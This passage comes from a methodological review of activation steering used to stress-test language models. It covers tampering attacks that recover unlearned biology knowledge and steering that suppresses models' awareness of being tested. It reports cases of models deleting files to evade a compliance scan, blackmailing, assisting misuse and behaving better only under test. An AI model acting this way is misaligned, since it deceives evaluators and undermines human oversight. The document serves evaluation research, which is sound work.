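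Prompting had little effect on quality but often gave weaker control, especially in small models. In Llama 3.2 1B, the average sentiment of news summaries was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt asking for optimism. Steering at strength 1 was no more effective than the optimistic prompt, with an average of 0.20. Strength 2 raised the average to 0.79, but quality began to decline near that strength.

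Toxicity was harder to produce. Steering alone usually had little effect on it until the text was already breaking down, which Braun and colleagues attribute to safety training. They suggest that strong steering bypasses this training by pushing activations outside their usual range, but they did not measure this directly. A toxic reply under such strong steering is poor evidence of what the model would write in normal use.

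Steering strengths are not directly comparable across studies, because their effect also depends on the vector's length, the layer and the model. Mishra and colleagues used a strength of 2 for the persona vector in Qwen but only 1 in Llama and Gemma, where 2 produced garbage. Such tests would be easier to compare if studies reported output quality at each strength and the vector's size relative to the model's activations.

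### Steering as a stress test

Despite these problems, changing a model's activations or weights can expose failures that prompting misses. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls such changes tampering. Che and colleagues point out that a search over prompts gives only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour, because another prompt might do more damage. Engineers design buildings to bear several times the expected load, and Che and colleagues argue for similarly severe tests of AI models.

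Their main experiment used versions of Llama 3 8B that had undergone unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge), in this case of hazardous biology. The original model scored 70% on a test of that knowledge. The best version from each of eight unlearning methods scored 24% to 32%, close to guessing. The strongest of five text attacks raised these scores to between 27% and 39%. The strongest of six tampering attacks raised them to between 57% and 71% for seven methods, and to 36% for the eighth, which had badly damaged the model's ability to write fluently.

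For most of the methods, a tester who could only prompt the model would have greatly underestimated how much knowledge remained. The most effective attacks briefly retrained the model, some of them on biology papers, so part of the gain could be new learning. But 16 or fewer training steps could undo the unlearning, which suggests much of the knowledge was still there.

Che and colleagues then tested whether tampering could predict the success of text attacks that nobody has invented yet, using the five known text attacks as stand-ins. The success of activation attacks and the success of retraining attacks both correlated with the success of the best text attack. Retraining also generally recovered more knowledge than text attacks did, so it gave a cautious estimate of what a text attacker could achieve.

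This support does not transfer fully to steering vectors, which were not among the attacks tested. The attacks on activations used perturbations optimised to bring out the unwanted behaviour, whereas a difference-of-means vector is an average over pairs of texts. The cautious estimate came from changing the weights, and it is not a guaranteed upper limit, since a future text attack could exploit a weakness that retraining does not expose. The theorem of Mishra and colleagues is another reason for caution about steering. If steered states almost never coincide with prompted ones, a model could withstand every vector in a test and still fail on some prompt.

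The risk implied by a steering failure depends on who can change the model. If the shop's assistant runs on a model with public weights, anyone who downloads it can add the same vector, so the failure is a direct risk. If customers can only send messages to a closed model, the failure is a reason to look for a message that causes the same behaviour. Until someone finds one, the steering result does not show that a customer could trigger the failure. Even a working message would not show how often ordinary customers trigger it.

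## Controls for steering experiments

A steering vector is usually named after the difference between the texts that produced it, but the name is only a hypothesis about what the vector does. Suppose the shop's assistant leaves the refund records alone in every simulated test, and a tester suspects that it behaves well only because it recognises the simulation. The tester subtracts a vector for "this is a test" from the activations, and the assistant now alters the records in 10% of runs. It may have stopped suspecting a test, but subtracting the vector may also have weakened its honesty directly, or disrupted its reasoning so much that it took the first action available. Anthropic uses this method to estimate how much evaluation awareness improves its models' test results, so how safe a model looks depends on which explanation is chosen.

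### A model with known deployment behaviour

The best evidence for steering comes from a model whose deployment behaviour the researchers already knew. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed*, Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write type hints (labels in Python code that state what kind of data a function expects) when it was being tested but not in deployment. Steering against evaluation awareness made the model write code as it does in deployment, even when the prompt contained a sign of a test. The researchers built the steering vector from the model before this training, so the vector could not have picked up the link between tests and type hints.

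Nobody knows how often an ordinary model would misbehave if it stopped suspecting a test, so almost any rise in misconduct can look like a success. Here the target can be measured, because it is the model's rate in deployed tasks. If the model wrote type hints in 80% of tests and 5% of deployed tasks, a vector that brought the 80% down to 40% would have closed only part of the gap.

In deployment, though, the model leaves out type hints, and a vector that damaged its coding style might have the same effect. Steering the model on requests that explicitly ask for type hints would reveal such damage. The larger limit is that training created a simple link between one kind of recognition and one harmless habit. In an ordinary model, suspecting a test may be linked to recognising that an action is harmful, and a vector could then weaken both.

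### Anthropic's tests of Claude

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) describes steering the model on 100 invented scenarios that each offer a chance of serious misconduct. Without steering, the model said more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, and it never misbehaved. Steering with any of the awareness vectors made it say this less often, and some of the vectors raised the rate of misconduct, to at most 8–9%. As a control, Anthropic steered with ten random features (directions learned by a sparse autoencoder). These reduced stated awareness less and caused no misconduct.

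General disruption is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. But the random features matched only the awareness features in length. Anthropic also steered with vectors from pairs of contrasting prompts, which had no matched control because their lengths were not equalised. One of these vectors produced the card's clearest example. In that test, the model receives information that a compliance scan may expose its own misconduct and that it could delete the files unnoticed. It refused to delete them without steering, but when steered away from "undergoing testing via a simulated conversation", it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files without discussing whether it should. Anthropic found this lack of discussion unusual for natural misconduct and suggested that steering might have degraded the model's reasoning.

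Anthropic also looked for a link between awareness features and misalignment in unsteered behaviour. It sampled 1,000 replies from an earlier version of the model and excluded those that mentioned a test. In the remaining replies, the activity of four awareness features predicted misalignment weakly but better than chance. This result is only a correlation, but unlike steering results, it comes from the model's normal states.

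Later cards used other vectors and controls. The table summarises the main results. Most come from automated audits in which another model improvises the scenario.

| Model and test | Control vectors | Misconduct with awareness suppressed | Misconduct with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, invented scenarios | random features | from 0% to at most 8–9% | none |
| Opus 4.5, audits | random features | modest rise | similar but weaker rise |
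| Opus 4.6, audits | unrelated sentence pairs | moderate rise for one of four vectors | much smaller effect |
| Mythos Preview, audits | unrelated sentence pairs | moderate rise for all three vectors | small or no significant effect |

For Opus 4.5, Anthropic attributed some of the rise to steering itself, which pushes the model out of distribution. In tests of sycophancy and of cooperation with deceiving a user, random features sometimes changed the scores as much as awareness vectors did, and some awareness vectors made the model behave better. Blackmail increased slightly under some awareness vectors but not under random features.

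For Opus 4.6, Anthropic derived its "random" controls from sentence pairs such as "The train arrived at the station" and "The train left the station." The one awareness vector with a moderate effect in the audits contrasted being tested with having a conversation. It also reduced stated awareness far more than the other three, which is consistent with awareness having suppressed misconduct. Misconduct increased most in cooperation with misuse and with harmful system prompts. Rates of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime stayed near zero.

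Anthropic suggests that the model may be more willing to assist misuse in real use than in tests, or that suspicion may be part of how it recognises misuse anywhere. In the second case, a visitor who tells a shop's AI assistant "I am the manager, approve this refund" might arouse the same suspicion on the live website as in a test. Suppressing that suspicion in a test would then make the assistant look more willing to assist misuse than it is in real use.

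The near-zero results also need careful interpretation because the suppression was incomplete. Anthropic applied an activation oracle, a model that describes another model's activations in words, to 50 random tokens from each blackmail transcript. Steering substantially reduced unstated awareness of being tested but left it fairly common. A transcript counted as showing awareness if even one of its 50 descriptions mentioned a test. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test on 2% of tokens, independently each time, it would flag 64% of transcripts from a model with no awareness (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). Some of the remaining awareness could therefore be an artefact of the measurement.

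A vector can also mix awareness with morality. Anthropic thought this unlikely for Sonnet 4.5, because the contrasting prompts did not refer to good or bad behaviour. The argument is weaker for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic derived one of that model's three vectors from prompts about an agent that behaves differently when observed, and these describe conduct as well as awareness. The behavioural changes were small, however. No steered transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception, and misconduct remained rarer than in the unsteered Opus 4.6. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports much higher stated awareness than in earlier models but only modest effects on behaviour.

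### Unrelated sentences with large effects

In 2026, the Model Transparency Team at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the Opus 4.6 method on GLM-5, a large model with public weights, using the blackmail scenario. The main finding was that a vector made from the sentences "She placed the book on the bottom shelf" and "She placed the book on the top shelf" changed the rate of blackmail about as much as a vector made from Hua and colleagues' prompts, according to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary of the team's post on the forum LessWrong.

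Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail. When steered towards the top shelf, the model did not blackmail anyone and very often said it was in a test. Effects did not always increase steadily with steering strength. One vector could make the model mention a test less often and also be less likely to misbehave in the runs where it did not mention one.

These results undermine the assumption that a vector whose meaning is unrelated to the tested behavior won't affect that behavior. They also show that averaging controls can be misleading. If one control raises the blackmail rate by 20 percentage points and another lowers it by 20, their average effect is zero. A targeted vector that raises the rate by 20 points then looks exceptional, even though one of the controls had the same effect.

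The GLM-5 results do not show that Anthropic's findings are wrong. GLM-5 is a different model, and in Anthropic's own audits of Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the unrelated pairs had smaller effects than the most effective awareness vectors. Blackmail by Opus 4.6 stayed near zero under every vector, so there was no increase to attribute to a faulty control. The UK team believes that Anthropic's experiments probably do show models gaming their evaluations, but that more work is needed to be confident of this.

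The shelf vector might even have worked by changing evaluation awareness, since it changed how often GLM-5 mentioned a test. Two sentences can be unrelated in meaning and still produce a difference that overlaps with awareness inside the network. A tester can check by removing the overlap. If *c* is the control vector and *v* the awareness vector, the part of *c* perpendicular to *v* is

*c*⊥ = *c* − (*c* · *v*) *v*/‖*v*‖².

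If *c*⊥ no longer affects blackmail, the control probably worked through the awareness direction. If it has nearly the same effect as *c*, a shift along that direction can't be the main cause. The check is only approximate, because later layers can turn a perpendicular shift into a change in awareness.

A similar problem arises with vectors that change what the model believes about its examiner. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* used 270 pairs of prompts that contrast an automated grader with a human evaluator. One commenter suggested that the Qwen model may associate the word "human" with honest and cooperative goals. Steering away from "human" might then weaken those goals, whatever the model believes about grading. Another commenter replicated the results and removed the component shared by the evaluator and criterion directions before steering, to isolate what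 each contributes. Pairs that contrast two kinds of human evaluator, or an automated grader with an automated assistant, would test the first commenter's suggestion more directly.

### The wording of the contrasting prompts

A tester who wants a vector for evaluation awareness must choose one prompt that mentions a test and one that does not. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measured how much this choice matters. Noël wrote six prompts that present a task as a test and six that present it as ordinary use, combined them into 36 pairs, and used the same tasks in every pair. For each model, each pair gave one direction, the difference between the average activations under its two prompts.

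Noël used each direction as a probe and did not steer any model. He measured how well each direction separated 400 other prompts labelled as tests or real use. The score is the largest |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer, where AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Earlier studies that used this score disagreed about whether larger models are more aware of being tested.

On four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, one pair of framings gave a correlation of +0.94 between the score and the logarithm of model size. Another pair, which differed only in its description of ordinary use, gave −0.82. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. A correlation from four points is usually very noisy, but the slope for each pair was similar when Noël recalculated it on separate halves of the 400 prompts (a reliability of 0.87). In two other model families,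 the correlation was also positive for some pairs and negative for others.

Noël then divided the variance of the scores among its sources. Differences between models accounted for 0.8%. Much more came from models responding differently to the same framing, so that one framing ranked a model first and another ranked it last. His measure of reliability, which runs from 0 to 1, is

*R* = σ²ₘ / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘ𝓌/*k* + σ²ₘᵢ/*n* + σ²ᵣ/(*kn*)).

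σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘ𝓌 is the variance from models responding differently to framings, σ²ₘᵢ is the variance from models responding differently to blocks of test items, and σ²ᵣ is the remaining variance. The tester uses *k* framings and *n* blocks of items. With one framing, *R* is 0.018 for one block and rises only to 0.021 with unlimited items.

Nine framings would bring *R* to the conventional standard of 0.80, but only if the models differ as much as earlier scores suggest. With the smaller differences that Noël measured, nine framings and unlimited items would give about 0.16. The 0.8% is partly due to his choice of models, since four members of one family may not differ much in awareness. Their scores, averaged over framings, spanned only 0.023. Reliability reached 0.26 in another family, still far below 0.80.

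Many of the scores also had little to do with awareness. A program that only counted words could distinguish the tests from the real prompts almost perfectly (AUROC 0.993), because only the tests were multiple-choice questions. Noël shuffled the labels used to derive one study's directions, which removed any information about testing, but the resulting directions still reached 70% to 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while the shuffled-label directions averaged 0.203 or 0.220, depending on the prompt format.

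*Eval awareness steering detects the test not the sabotage* used a dataset that controls for format and found a direction in Llama 3.1 8B that detected test framing with an AUROC of about 0.81. The project also examined whether the direction predicts which questions the model deliberately gets wrong and, as the title indicates, it did not. A tester who wants to steer with such a direction needs separate evidence that it affects the model's behavior.

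Noël's measurements of the directions matter most for steering, because steering vectors come from the same kind of subtraction. Directions from the same framing but different tasks were almost identical, with a cosine of 0.9995, while directions from different framings had an average cosine of 0.37. That average includes pairs of framings that share one of their two descriptions. The variance shares Noël reports imply that two framings with no description in common should have a cosine of about 0.27. A push of length 1 along one of these directions would therefore move the activation about 0.27 along the other and 0.96 at right angles to it.

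Averaging directions from several framings gives a better estimate of what they share. Suppose each direction consists of a shared part and a part specific to its framing, and the specific parts are unrelated to each other. If the cosine between framings is 0.27, a single direction has a cosine of 0.52 with the shared part, while the average of six has 0.83. Anthropic averaged over a variety of prompts for two of its Opus 4.6 vectors, but the vector with the largest effect came from a single pair of sentences. Even the shared part may include something other than awareness, such as a formal tone common to all the framings.

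Vectors for other concepts show the same sensitivity. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors built from different kinds of hint and from different question sets. In Gemma 3 12B, three of the four vectors for different hints pointed in similar directions, while smaller models showed no consistent agreement. Steering affected behaviour only in Gemma 3 12B. The main comparison took each vector from its own best layer, and the vectors that disagreed mostly came from very early layers. A low cosine similarity may therefore reflect a difference between layers as well as between hints.

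### Inputs on which a vector works backwards

Even a well-built steering vector can have opposite effects on different inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024) reports that a vector's effect varied greatly between inputs, and that on some inputs it pushed the model away from the intended behaviour. An average over scenarios can hide this because opposite effects cancel.

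Part of the problem comes from the training pairs. A common recipe, which *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) also follows, takes a multiple-choice question and appends either the answer that shows the behaviour or the one that does not. The two texts differ only in the answer token, for example "A" or "B". If "A" shows the behaviour in a share *q* of the pairs, the average difference contains

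(2*q* − 1)(*a*_A − *a*_B),

where *a*_A − *a*_B is the difference that the letter alone makes. At *q* = 0.7, the vector contains 40% of this difference, so it pushes towards "A" as well as towards the behaviour. On a question where "B" shows the behaviour, the two pushes conflict, and the wrong one may win. Tan and colleagues found that biases of this sort accounted for a substantial part of the apparent effect for some concepts. Using each letter equally often removes this particular bias, but not others, such as a difference in length or tone between the answers.

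*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) changed models' weights to make them more or less aware of being tested. This affected their compliance with harmful requests and their use of stereotypes, but the size and direction of the effect varied between models. A steering vector that exposes hidden misconduct in one model may therefore make another behave better.

### Models that notice the steering

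Some models can detect steering, although steering experiments assume that they don't. Lindsey (2025) injected concept vectors into Claude models and asked whether they detected anything, which they sometimes did, but not reliably. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open-weight models and found internal signs of detection that the final layers suppressed, so a model's denial is weak evidence that it detected nothing. Other researchers have trained much smaller models to detect steering reliably.

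Detection is a particular problem when steering is meant to suppress evaluation awareness, because a model that notices something odd about its own state has a new reason to think that someone is experimenting on it. *Avoiding steering awareness by optimizing steering* gives the Opus 4.6 experiments as an example of high-stakes steering where detection could matter. It argues that detection need not change a model's behaviour, but that a tester who sees only the behaviour cannot tell whether it did. Control vectors help because a model that notices any strong steering should react to them too. Testers could also estimate how often the model notices by asking about its state in separate runs, which avoids mentioning the steering in the test itself.

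### Choosing the controls

Because of the problems with prompts, a tester should frame the same contrast in several ways. In the shop example, the tester could build one vector from statements that the conversation is a test, another from descriptions of graders, and a third from signs that the mailbox is simulated. Reporting each vector's result separately is better than reporting only the average or the most effective vector, because a result that appears with only one framing may be due to its specific wording.

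A random vector of the same length as the steering vector shows the effect of adding a vector of that size in an arbitrary direction. In an activation of 4,096 numbers, its typical cosine with any given direction is about 1/√4096, or 0.016, so it barely changes the activation along the directions that affect honesty or suspicion. A contrast vector from an unrelated sentence pair is a stricter control because it follows a direction that the model uses to represent ordinary text.

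Controls work best in both directions and in large numbers. Let Δ(*v*) be the change in the misconduct rate when the tester steers with *v*, and let *c*₁ to *c*ₘ be the controls. If the targeted vector is no different in kind from the controls, the chance of an effect at least as large as the one observed is about

*p* = (1 + number of controls with |Δ(*c*ⱼ)| ≥ |Δ(*v*)|) / (*m* + 1).

Suppose the unsteered assistant alters the records in 20% of runs. The results might look like this, with invented figures.

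| Vector | Records altered (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Away from "this is a test" | 36 | +16 |
| Book on bottom shelf, not top | 35 | +15 |
| Train arrived, not left | 6 | −14 |
| Cup full, not empty | 22 | +2 |
| Door open, not closed | 17 | −3 |

The controls have an average effect of zero, but two of them change the rate almost as much as the awareness vector does. With four controls, *p* cannot fall below 0.2, however many times the tester runs each one. With ten, the number of random features in the Sonnet 4.5 tests, the minimum is 0.09, and 19 are needed to reach 0.05. A tester who tries many awareness vectors and reports the most effective one needs a stricter threshold. Because *p* calculated this way does not depend on how far the effect exceeds the controls, a very large effect can be convincing with fewer controls.

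Every vector should also be run at a range of strengths, because a single strength can test one vector at its peak effect and another past its peak, especially when effects rise and then fall as they did in GLM-5. Two vectors of equal length can also degrade the output by different amounts, so it is worth comparing them at strengths that reduce its quality equally. Anthropic used roughly the highest strength that kept garbled output negligible, which was 0.25 times the average activation length at the middle layer for Opus 4.5 and 0.1 times for Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.6 figure applied to vectors from all layers, so the steering was not necessarily weaker.

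To measure this damage, the UK team tested the steered GLM-5 on mathematics problems and software tool use. In a test for deliberate underperformance, Anthropic found no significant change in Opus 4.6's accuracy on two sets of biology questions. These checks can catch a general loss of ability, but a model that no longer thinks before it acts may still answer exam questions well. Sonnet 4.5 may have acted without thinking in this way when it deleted the files. A closer check would test the same skill in a harmless setting. The tester could ask the steered assistant to tidy the shop's files, include a note that one folder has no backup yet, and see whether the assistant still deletes that folder.
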